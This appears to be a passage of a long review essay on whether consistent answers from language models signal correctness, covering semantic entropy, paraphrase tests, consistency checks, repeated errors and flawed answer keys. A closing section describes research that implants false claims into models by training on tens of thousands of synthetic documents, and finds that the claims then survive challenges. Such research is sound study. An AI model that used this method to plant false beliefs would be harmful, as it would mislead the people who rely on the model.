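*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) uses the score to decide when to pass a question from a small model to a larger one. Qwen 0.5B answered one multiple-choice question with D, A, B, D and C in five samples. The score was 1.92 bits, the same as for the question about the capital of Brazil. This exceeded a threshold of 1.34, so the software passed the question to the larger model, which correctly chose B.

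Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect replies that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. They describe these as only a subset of the false statements that models make. A model that answers "Sydney" every time is wrong but not arbitrary, so they were not trying to detect this kind of error.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Researchers often judge a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score unrelated to correctness has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1.

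In the example, we can take the commonest answer to each question as the model's reply. Rome and Ottawa are right, while Sydney and Rio de Janeiro are wrong, so there are four comparisons to make. By pairwise agreement:

- Rome ties with Sydney (0.5).
- Rome ranks above Rio de Janeiro (1).
- Ottawa ranks below Sydney (0).
- Ottawa ranks above Rio de Janeiro (1).

The AUROC is 2.5/4, or about 0.63. Without the question about Australia it would be 1, so the result depends heavily on how many popular misconceptions the researchers include.

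TruthfulQA consists of questions chosen for that reason. On this set, *The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. Average entropy was higher for wrong answers (0.115) than for correct ones (0.060), but the two groups overlapped too much for the score to be of much use on a single question. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.92.

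AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it does not give the probability that an answer is right. If a model gets very few questions right, a score can have a respectable AUROC even though most of the top-ranked answers are wrong.

### What agreement across paraphrases predicts

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had a language model write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions, and tested 34 models on them. The models' ranking stayed fairly stable, but their scores fell. The original wording of a benchmark therefore seems good enough for comparing models, but the scores it produces overestimate how well they will do when people phrase the questions differently.

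Their results also suggest how a useless model could be perfectly stable. Falcon 7B, EuroLLM 1.7B and two versions of BLOOM had the same accuracy as one another on each of the six benchmarks, to the nearest percent. The accuracies were between 22 and 27 percent, about what guessing among four options would achieve. The scores would match like this if all four models always chose the same option number. The researchers kept the options in their original order, so a model that always chose option 1 would give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question.

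A model's average accuracy can stay the same while many of its individual answers change. On TruthfulQA, Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen-3 1.7B was right on 16.9 percent of the original questions, and on the same percentage when they gave each question its most common grade across the paraphrases. Yet the two grades differed for 23.1 percent of the questions. GPT-4.1 averaged 73.7 percent accuracy on the same benchmark, but it was right under every wording for 58.5 percent of questions and under at least one wording for 85.7 percent.

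They treat at least one correct answer as a sign that the model has the knowledge but cannot retrieve it reliably, because a lucky guess is very unlikely when the possible answers are so varied. This reasoning is convincing for a date of birth, but less so when there are only a few plausible answers, since a model that tries several of them will often give the right one.

From their figures one can calculate how often a model was right when its replies received the same grade under every wording.

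| Model | Questions | Right on original wording | Right when all grades matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | TruthfulQA | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen-3 32B | TruthfulQA | 65% | 68% |
| Qwen-3 32B, with reasoning | TruthfulQA | 82% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 38% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | SimpleQA | 16% | 11% |

On TruthfulQA, answers from all four models were somewhat more likely to be correct when the grades matched. On SimpleQA, matching grades made little difference for GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 Mini's answers were less likely to be correct when the grades matched.

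Much of this is probably because stability was measured by comparing grades rather than the answers themselves. A model that gives a different wrong answer under every wording is graded "incorrect" each time, so its grades match. A model that always declines to answer also counts as stable. A user who reads the replies would notice that the wrong answers differ and would not mistake a refusal for an answer, so the percentages in the last column are probably too low for such a user, especially on SimpleQA, where wrong answers are common and can take many forms.

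Faghih and colleagues also asked models to write several paraphrases of a question before answering it. Six of seven models then got more SimpleQA questions right, which the researchers present as an improvement, but these models also attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent of all questions, while its incorrect answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent. The share of its attempted questions that it got right fell from 19 to 15 percent. For GPT-4.1, that share rose from 44 to 45 percent.

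### Do detectors pick up errors or inconsistency?

Two equally accurate models can make quite different kinds of error. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, use the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where different prompts give a model similar accuracy but different answers to particular questions. They measure it by ambiguity, the share of questions for which at least two prompts lead to different answers. In the capitals example, ambiguity is 2 out of 4.

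On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were both right about 35 percent of the time. Shuffling the answer options typically changed either model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But ambiguity was 61 percent for the Llama 2 model and 31 percent for the Llama 3 model, so asking again with the options in another order is less likely to expose the Llama 3 model's mistakes.

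Ganesh and colleagues call an answer consistent if pairwise agreement is at least 0.8, and random otherwise. By this standard the model's answer about Canada is random, even though it is usually right. Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, while far more of those on Med-HALT were random. The difference is plausible, since the models may have learned popular misconceptions but only guessed at medicine. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers reordered the worked examples in the prompt for TruthfulQA and the answer options for Med-HALT, and reordering the options may be a harsher test.

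Ganesh and colleagues then examined four methods for detecting false answers. One, for example, measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and another compares the answer with further samples from the same model. For each of 16 models, they averaged a detector's scores for correct answers and for wrong ones, then tested whether the two averages differed reliably across the models. They did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers.

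Testing four detectors on three question sets gave 12 tests for consistency and 12 for correctness. At the usual threshold (p < 0.05), the detectors separated consistent from inconsistent answers in 11 tests, but correct from wrong answers in only 6. On TruthfulQA, all four detectors separated answers by consistency and none by correctness.

These results are good evidence that the detectors are better at detecting inconsistency than error. Ganesh and colleagues overstate this when they write that detectors "detect consistency, not correctness", because half the tests for correctness succeeded, and in two of the 12 combinations the evidence was stronger for correctness than for consistency. A low p-value also doesn't show that a difference is large, so an AUROC for each task would have been more informative. Newer models and detectors might do better.

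Giving a model documents can also affect stability. When the researchers added Wikipedia passages to the prompt, more answers became consistently right. But some errors that had been consistent became random, because the search program found different passages for different wordings. The added randomness may help someone who rewords questions, since an error that varies is easier to notice.

### Checks across related questions

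Besides paraphrases, which all have the same correct answer, a test can use related questions whose answers differ but must be consistent with each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies such tests to subjects where people cannot easily check the answers. In one example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage, because no team can win without doing so.

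They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win. In 200,000 such positions, the program's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. In 78 of 1,560 cases in a test on bail decisions, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused bail to a defendant but granted it after the researchers made the criminal record worse.

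When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast future events, its answers to paraphrases differed by more than 20 percentage points for 12.5 percent of questions. Violations of similar size occurred in 10.9 percent of the checks on an event and its opposite, and in 58.8 percent of those based on Bayes' rule. Making a model pass one check does not necessarily make it more consistent in general. When GPT-4 was told to consider the opposite question before answering, violations for opposites fell to 2.9 percent, but those for paraphrases rose to 17.3 percent and those for Bayes' rule to 68.6 percent.

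#### Consistency and accuracy in forecasting

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, examined whether checks of this kind predict accuracy. They measured inconsistency by how much someone could profit from it. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Republicans and the Democrats a 60 percent chance of winning an election, and will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the chosen party wins. Someone can sell it one bet on each party, collect $1.20, and pay out no more than $1, making at least 20 cents whoever wins.

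The researchers assume a more elaborate market in which prices move as people trade. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(p(1−q)) + √((1−p)q)]

Forecasts of 50 and 60 percent miss a total of 100 percent by ten points, as do forecasts of 89 and 1 percent, but the first pair scores about 0.01 and the second about 0.06. This is reasonable because the same error matters more near the extremes. An 11 percent chance is 11 times as large as a 1 percent chance, while a 60 percent chance is only 1.2 times as large as a 50 percent chance.

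They compared inconsistency with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. More consistent models generally made better forecasts, but the correlation depended on the check:

| Check | Rule | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
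|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for both wordings | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The conditional check may have done best because it is harder to pass without knowing anything about the subject. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who says 50 percent to everything passes the paraphrase and negation checks. The conditional check would catch this forecaster, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

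The researchers tested only a few forecasters, and more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 for the prediction-market questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The results compare whole forecasters, so a user cannot use them to decide which of one model's forecasts to trust. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove inconsistencies, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate.

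#### Judging critiques

Caspar Oesterheld wanted to know whether consistency could help train models in philosophy, where people often disagree about the right answer. In a small experiment reposted on the forum LessWrong, models scored critiques on conceptual topics. Oesterheld measured how much rewording the critiques changed the scores, and compared this with how badly each model ranked the critiques.

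The measure includes two corrections. First, Oesterheld divides the inconsistency by the overall variance of the model's scores, because otherwise a model that gives every critique the same score would appear perfectly consistent. The second correction subtracts the difference expected from random variation between samples. Suppose a model's scores have a variance of 0.04 and the same true average for both versions of a critique. If the researcher takes ten samples of each version, the expected squared difference between the two sample averages is still 0.04/10 + 0.04/10, or 0.008. Without subtracting this amount, the researcher would mistake noise for an effect of the wording.

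Across 32 models, inconsistency and judging error had a correlation of 0.38, which fell to 0.19 when Oesterheld included one extremely inconsistent model. Differences in general ability could explain some of this correlation, so Oesterheld also tested a single model, GPT-5 Nano, with 116 combinations of prompt and temperature. The correlation was 0.24, so inconsistency accounted for about 6 percent of the variance in judging error. For Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was only 0.03.

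#### Neighbouring facts

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, use related questions to find correct answers that a model might easily abandon. They began with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. After they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy on them fell to 33.8 percent.

Their score multiplies how often the model answers the main question correctly by the geometric mean of how often it answers the related questions correctly. For example, one main question is who was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The answer is Marcelo Viana, and related questions might be about his career. If the model always gets the main question right, and gets four related ones right 100, 90, 80 and 50 percent of the time, its score is 1 × (1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^¼,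 or about 0.77.

When other agents tried to mislead Qwen2.5-32B in a test, its accuracy fell by 16.0 percent on the 35 percent of questions with the highest scores and by 25.7 percent on the 35 percent with the lowest. The model's answers to all these questions had been perfectly consistent beforehand, so the score shows a weakness that repeated sampling does not.

But users cannot use this measure to check whether a doubtful answer is true. Calculating it requires the correct answers to the main question and all the related ones, and Xu and colleagues tested it only on questions that the models had already answered correctly. A model might give a false answer just as consistently if its answers to related questions were in line with the same mistake.

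### Contradiction and coherence

If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. A reader can see this without knowing the subject, but can't tell which one is wrong. Answers that are consistent with each other may all be right, but they can still all be wrong. Suppose a model has swapped the latitudes of Rome and New York. Its answers will put New York at 41.9 degrees north, Rome at 40.7, and New York farther north than Rome. These answers are consistent, but all three are false.

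Suppose a user asks a model to compare the latitudes of five cities, two at a time. There are ten comparisons, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. Only 120 of them correspond to an ordering of the five cities. The other 904 contain a contradiction, such as placing A north of B, B north of C and C north of A, so checking for contradictions rules out 88 percent of the possible sets. Of the remaining 120, only one is entirely correct, and another reverses the true order and gets all ten comparisons wrong. The check can also rule out a set that has nine of the ten comparisons right.

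A model answering at random would pass this test about 12 percent of the time, so passing is fairly good evidence against random guessing, but not against a systematic mistake such as confusing north and south.

Paraphrases of a question share one correct answer, so the proportion of correct answers can't be higher than the share of the most common answer. In the table of capitals, that share averages 0.75, so a user who knows none of the capitals can still conclude that at least a quarter of the answers are wrong. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since a model that answers "Sydney" every time it is asked for Australia's capital has a share of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

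### Finding out how often stable answers are right

A user can turn a stable answer into a probability by testing the model on questions of the same kind with known answers. This is a form of calibration, which means matching stated probabilities to how often answers are right. The user asks the model each question under the same framings, keeps the stable answers, and calculates the fraction that are correct. That fraction estimates the highest confidence that a stable answer can justify.

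The user has to do this separately for each model. In Jacomy and Borra's experiment with birth dates, GPT-4 was usually right when it was perfectly consistent, but FLAN-T5, a much weaker model, was perfectly consistent for four people and wrong about all of them.

Estimating how often stable answers are correct also takes a fair number of questions. If the true rate were only 86 percent, 20 out of 20 stable answers would still be correct about one time in 20. For 100 out of 100, the corresponding true rate is about 97 percent. The framings must also be equally demanding for the questions with known answers and the new ones.

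Even a careful estimate may not apply to new questions. In the table of matching grades above, GPT-4.1's figure is 84 percent on TruthfulQA but 41 percent on SimpleQA. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers graded the answers, but SimpleQA is also much harder for the model. Someone who calibrated on TruthfulQA would be far too confident about the obscure facts in SimpleQA.

The same can happen within one subject. Jacomy and Borra found that GPT-4's consistency index typically reached 80 percent only for people whose English Wikipedia pages had at least about 100,000 views over five years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stable birth dates are right 97 percent of the time for famous people and 70 percent for obscure ones. If 90 percent of the stable answers in the calibration set are about famous people, about 94 percent of the stable answers in that set will be right. If only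 30 percent of the user's own stable answers are about famous people, about 78 percent of them should be right. The user could avoid this error by calibrating separately for famous and obscure people, but only after realizing that fame matters.

Some differences between known and new questions are harder to correct. The answer to a settled question is more likely to have been written down, so it is more likely to be in a model's training data. Users often need help with unsettled questions, which a calibration set cannot include because it requires known answers.

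Forecasting has this problem too. Paleka and colleagues measured the link between consistency and accuracy on events decided in the summer of 2024. They suggest that consistency might also predict accuracy over longer periods, and have prepared 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028. Until those events are decided, nobody can tell whether the more consistent models were also more accurate.

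## Wrong answers that survive every rewording

Calibration can show how often stable answers are wrong, but not which ones or why. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted mistakes that a model repeats. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 72 billion weights, on questions from TriviaQA (general trivia) and SciQ (science). They asked each question once under greedy decoding and 15 more times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5, then used a program to check whether the replies implied one another. If all 16 replies meant the same thing and were wrong, the model had made a self-consistent error. Any other wrong answer was an inconsistent error.

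Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Invented numbers show what this could mean for a user:

| Out of 1,000 questions | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Same right answer every time | 500 | 850 |
| Same wrong answer every time | 60 | 60 |
| Answers vary, greedy answer right | 200 | 50 |
| Answers vary, greedy answer wrong | 240 | 40 |

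When the large model gives the same answer again, that answer is right 93 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the small model, so it deserves more confidence. But users who rely on contradictions to warn them of errors will catch only 40 percent of the large model's by asking again, compared with 80 percent of the small model's.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, found a less uniform pattern. They called an error high-confidence if a model's samples agreed on it more than they agreed, on average, on right answers. On TriviaQA, such errors made up 20 percent of all errors by Llama 3.1 8B and 53 percent of those by Llama 3.3 70B. For Qwen2.5, the share rose from 32 percent at 7 billion weights to 42 percent at 72 billion. On Natural Questions, a set of real web searches, the share rose for Llama but fell from 32 to 22 percent for Qwen. As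 a proportion of all questions, high-confidence errors were more common in the larger Llama model and less common in the larger Qwen model. Each model had its own threshold, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some families of models make fewer repeated errors as they get larger.

### Detecting errors that never vary

Tan and colleagues also tested whether existing detectors notice self-consistent errors. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, where 0.5 means that the detector does no better than chance:

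| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe, plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. If all the samples agree, the entropy is zero, and no right answer can score lower. An AUROC of 0.46 would result if 92 percent of the right answers also had zero entropy and the rest had more. The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't force those detectors to fail. They all did worse on self-consistent errors, but the probe still did much better than chance, so the model's internal activity contained some information about the error that was not apparent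 from its answers.

The last row is a detector that Tan and colleagues designed themselves. A second model, the verifier, reads the question together with the first model's answer. A small classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, turns the verifier's internal activity into an error score. The detector then combines this with the score from the first model's own probe:

combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × verifier's score

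The researchers chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, by testing values on a separate set of questions. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best value was 1, which meant ignoring the first model's score. Much of the gain from a large verifier therefore seems to come from having a more knowledgeable model check the answer. Verifiers with only 3 billion parameters also helped, but less. The method requires labeled examples and access to both models' internal activity, so someone typing questions into a chat service can't use it.

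The researchers tried a second model because different models rarely made the same self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error just as consistently on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. This is encouraging, but the second model was five times as large and probably knew more of the answers. Two models of similar strength might share more errors.

### Would another wording have exposed them?

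Tan and colleagues resampled only one wording of each question, so some of the self-consistent errors they found might have disappeared under another. A model can also give 15 matching answers without being certain. If it assigns a wrong answer a probability of 0.82 and the right one 0.18, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.95 and 0.05, and the model will repeat the wrong answer 15 times in a row about half the time. A slightly different prompt might make the right answer more likely than the wrong one.

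Models sometimes make confident mistakes on questions they can answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) finds that when a model gets a question wrong despite having the necessary knowledge, it does so with high certainty in 9 to 43 percent of cases, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Rewording has a fair chance of catching these confident errors, but *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that some of them recur in different settings, so rewording will not catch them all.

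Faghih and colleagues paraphrased TruthfulQA questions and put them to GPT-4.1. The model missed about a quarter of the questions in their original wording, and it missed 55.2 percent of those under every paraphrase too. The share on which it made the same error throughout may be lower, because declining to answer also counted as a miss and the wrong answers may have differed from one another.

Letting a model reason before answering reduced the number of errors, but rewording the question did not generally correct a larger share of those that remained. With reasoning, Qwen-3 14B's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 63 to 76 percent, while the share of its missed questions that it got wrong under every paraphrase rose from 63 to 77 percent. That share rose in four of the six sizes of Qwen-3 and fell in the other two.

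The consistent errors that Ganesh and colleagues found on TruthfulQA are weaker evidence, because the researchers changed only the order of the worked examples in the prompt, not the wording of the questions. A more direct test would draw many samples under many wordings and count how often the same wrong answer appears in all of them.

Challenging the model does not work well as a substitute. When Xu and colleagues asked models to reconsider their answers, the models kept high-confidence errors more often than other errors.

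### Misconceptions in the training text

A model trained to imitate human writing will tend to repeat people's mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which makes sense if larger models are better at reproducing the text they learned from, including its misconceptions.

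Lin and colleagues also tested the models on paraphrased questions, and Ganesh and colleagues report that overall accuracy stayed about the same. Quirks of phrasing are therefore unlikely to explain the low scores as a whole, though individual answers may still have changed.

The trend with size has since reversed. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 20 percent for the smallest Qwen-3 model to 65 percent for the largest. Lin and colleagues had predicted that training models to do something other than imitate web text would help more than making them bigger, and developers now do this routinely. Faghih and colleagues graded answers differently and used fewer questions, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 58 percent. The questions have also been public since 2021, and the answers may have been in later models' training data.

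In a typical example, Llama 3 8B Instruct persistently answered Rosa Parks when asked who was the first person in the civil rights movement to refuse to give up her seat on a bus to a white passenger. Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier. Ganesh and colleagues attribute the error to the fact that far more people have written about Parks. They based this explanation on web searches and did not trace the model's training data, so it is a plausible guess.

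Xu and colleagues tested the cause more directly by training models on facts about invented things, so that prior knowledge couldn't interfere. They mixed in false answers in varying proportions, and high-confidence errors increased faster when those answers were concentrated on one falsehood than when they were scattered over several. This resembles the reasoning about guesses in the birthday example, since people who share a popular misconception all make the same mistake instead of different ones that compete with one another.

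It also suggests why rewording is a weak test here. People have told the story of Rosa Parks in thousands of ways, so a model has probably learned to associate her name with almost any wording of the question.

### Outdated facts and copied mistakes

Training text can be wrong now even if it was correct when written. Burundi moved its political capital from Bujumbura to Gitega in 2019. Text written before then correctly named Bujumbura, and a model that learned mostly from older text could give that answer under every framing. Asking for the capital in 2015 and the capital now is a better test than rewording, because the two answers should differ. If the model answers Bujumbura to both, it may be out of date, though identical answers would be correct for a country that never moved its capital.

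Copying can turn one person's mistake into a stable answer. If an encyclopedia misprints a date of birth and a hundred websites repeat it, the model is trained on a hundred passages that agree. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, concentrated falsehoods of this kind produced the most high-confidence errors. Rewording the question cannot reveal the copying, so the user would have to find out where the date came from, for instance by looking for a birth certificate or a parish register.

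### A familiar answer to a different question

A model can also learn something true and apply it where it doesn't belong. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and may have Lyme disease, for whom the right choice was amoxicillin. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama 3 8B switched between answers, while Llama 3 8B Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. The Instruct model is therefore the more dangerous of the two to rely on, despite its consistency. It may have given the standard answer and overlooked the pregnancy, since tetracyclines are a usual treatment for Lyme disease in other adults.

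The same fault appears in much stronger models. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) sorts wrong answers to physics questions by cause. Weaker models mostly apply the wrong physics. Stronger ones usually get the physics right, but sometimes miscalculate, answer a slightly different question or give a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question calls for.

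Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *TheoPhysEval*, when they gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting values from a related paper instead of using the ones specified in the problem. It did not make this mistake without internet access. In another, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied published five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem.

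Near-duplicates in the training data may contribute to such errors. Some of the models that Xu and colleagues trained made high-confidence errors even when all the training data were correct. For each high-confidence error, the training data contained an average of 27 similar questions whose correct answer was the one the model wrongly gave. After the researchers removed the most similar examples and retrained, the error rate fell from 6.8 to 3.8 percent, and high-confidence errors fell from 0.7 to 0.1 percent of all answers. They chose which examples to remove based on errors they had already found, so a developer who doesn't know the errors in advance should expect a smaller gain.

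A user can check for this fault by changing the detail that the model may have ignored. As with the two clinics, the test is useful when the change should lead to a different answer. If the answer is still tetracycline when the patient is not pregnant, the pregnancy probably played no part in it.

### A model that always says "yes"

A model may also tend to give the same answer whatever the question is about. Suppose a model answers "yes" to everything. If it is asked whether Rome is farther north than New York in a hundred different wordings, it will answer "yes" each time and get a perfect consistency score, but it would do the same if Rome were farther south.

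Psychologists faced this problem with questionnaires. Someone who ticks "agree" beside every statement will get matching scores on two tests of anxiety, but also a high score on a test of ambition. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that a good measure needs both convergent validity, meaning that it agrees with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity, meaning that it agrees less closely with measures of different traits. Paraphrasing a question provides evidence only of convergent validity. To test discriminant validity, the user has to ask matched questions that have a different correct answer.

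The table compares three imaginary models. One answers correctly, one answers "yes" whenever it can and otherwise names Rome, and one gets the comparison backwards.

| Question | Knows the answer | Favours "yes" and "Rome" | Has it backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Rome farther north than New York? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does Rome lie to the north of New York? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is New York farther north than Rome? | No | Yes | Yes |
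| Which of the two is farther north? | Rome | Rome | New York |
| Which of the two is farther south? | New York | Rome | Rome |

The two paraphrases at the top cannot distinguish the model that knows the answer from the biased one. Swapping the cities or asking about the south distinguishes them, because the correct answer changes. None of these questions detects the learned falsehood in the last column, because those answers also change when they should and never contradict one another.

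A tester could also ask "Is it false that Rome is farther north than New York?", but the result is harder to interpret. A model that wrongly says "yes" might favour "yes" or might have misread the negation. Swapping the cities avoids the negation. In a multiple-choice test, the equivalent is to keep the options in place and change the question so that a different option becomes correct. A model that always picks the first option will then get at least one version wrong.

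Most biased models are probably less extreme, and a user can measure the bias with claims already known to be true or false. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 95 out of 100 true claims and to 60 out of 100 false ones. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 95/60, or about 1.6, which raises an even chance that a claim is true to only 61 percent. A "no" is much stronger evidence. The model answers "no" to 5 true claims and 40 false ones, so a claim it rejects has an 89 percent chance of being false. A test set with only true claims would hide the bias, because the model would score 95 percent.

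These figures account for the bias but do not remove it. If the bias makes the model say "yes" to a particular false claim, the model may say "yes" to every paraphrase of it, and the likelihood ratio will stay near 1.6 however many the user tries.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these tests depend on the researchers knowing the right answer. When a strong model's answer to a hard question is stable but disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong.

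Chandra and colleagues found this with their physics problems. Experts supplied a solution to each one, and the organisers turned the answers into numbers that were hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several problems, but when the organisers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions to these problems, and each corrected solution matched Astra's. With internet access, Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. The organisers also found that two problems left some conventions open, so more than one number could be right, and they changed the key to accept the conventions the agents had chosen.

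They ran each agent on every problem only once with internet access and once without it, so they did not measure whether Astra's answers were stable. A calculation with invented numbers suggests how much stability could have helped to identify errors in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for 5 percent of problems and the model for 10 percent, and that their errors are independent and never the same. When they disagree, the key is wrong about 34 percent of the time. Now suppose the model always repeats its right answers on a second attempt, but repeats only three in ten of its wrong ones. If it repeats an answer that differs from the key, the chance that the key is wrong rises to 62 percent.

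The model's overall accuracy matters at least as much. If it were wrong on only 2 percent of problems, a single disagreement between the model and the key would mean a 72 percent chance that the key was wrong. But a researcher who rechecks only the disagreements will miss any problem on which the key and the model give the same wrong answer.

Some of the persistent errors on TruthfulQA also depend on debatable answer keys. One key names Claudette Colvin as the first to refuse to give up her seat, in 1955, but Irene Morgan refused on a bus in Virginia in 1944. Whether Morgan counts depends on when one thinks the civil rights movement began, though Rosa Parks is wrong either way. A less clear error came when Llama 3 8B Instruct was asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie. It replied that the mouse would probably ask for a glass of milk, as in a well-known picture book. The key's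 answer is about fat and sugar, but many people who ask this question will be thinking of the book.

Faulty keys could explain part of the trend that Tan and colleagues found. If the key is wrong about a question, a weak model will probably give various wrong answers, while a strong one may give the right answer every time, which the grader will record as a self-consistent error. As models improve, more of the errors caused by faulty keys will be of this kind, even as the models' real errors become rarer. To measure this effect, someone would have to check the larger models' repeated "errors" against sources other than the key.

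## Stability produced by training

Ordinary mistakes are hard to trace to their source, so it is hard to tell what made them stable. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided this problem by deliberately training false claims into models. They knew each claim was false, knew which texts they had used to train it in, and could compare the trained model with the original. This comes close to a controlled experiment on whether a false answer can be as stable as a true one.

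The researchers used 24 false claims, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Each claim came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned this description into 40,000 documents, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mixture. They also tried two lighter methods. One was to put the claim into the instructions at the start of a prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 versions. The other was to edit the model's weights directly.

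Then they gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered but did not appear. For example, they asked it to write software for a smart oven, or to estimate what bakeries spend on maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. After training on the documents, the model generally relied on the false claim. Training on a false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The persuasive prompt also did well on these tasks, while direct editing did poorly.

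The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, asked it to find the error in a passage that stated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. A model that had only seen the claim in its prompt often gave it up, while a model trained on the documents usually kept it and often argued back with details from them.

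The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers, on six of the claims and tried four ways of making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None of the four consistently weakened the false claims. In one reply the model mentioned that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

Some claims took hold much better than others. Claims that contradict basic knowledge took hold least, such as the claim that gravity falls off with the cube of distance instead of the square. A model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Someone who only reworded the physics problems would have missed this conflict.

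The claims about events after the model's training data ended are weak evidence for a different reason. The original model often favoured the false version too, because the real events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. The strongest evidence comes from the claims in between, which were false versions of known events and subtle technical falsehoods. Training on these contradicted what the model had already learned, yet most of the false claims still survived.

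### What surviving a challenge is worth

Slocum and colleagues knew that the claim was false, so they could treat an answer that survived their challenges as a sign of how firmly the model held the claim. A user who puts the same challenges to a model sees the same behaviour without knowing whether the claim is true.

How much the user learns depends on how often true answers survive a challenge compared with false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of true answers survive, along with 90 percent of plausible false answers and 40 percent of absurd ones. Survival then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 against an absurd falsehood, but only about 1.06 against a plausible one. If the user starts at 50 percent, confidence rises to 70 percent when the alternative is an absurd falsehood, which most people would have doubted anyway, but only to 51 percent when it is a plausible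 one.

The experiment may make false claims look more durable than they usually are. Few ordinary mistakes are repeated in 40,000 documents with consistent details, and the variety of the documents was a large part of why the training worked. But those documents also had to outweigh the text about cakes already in the model's training data, and a popular misconception may have far more text supporting it.

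### What the model's internal activity adds

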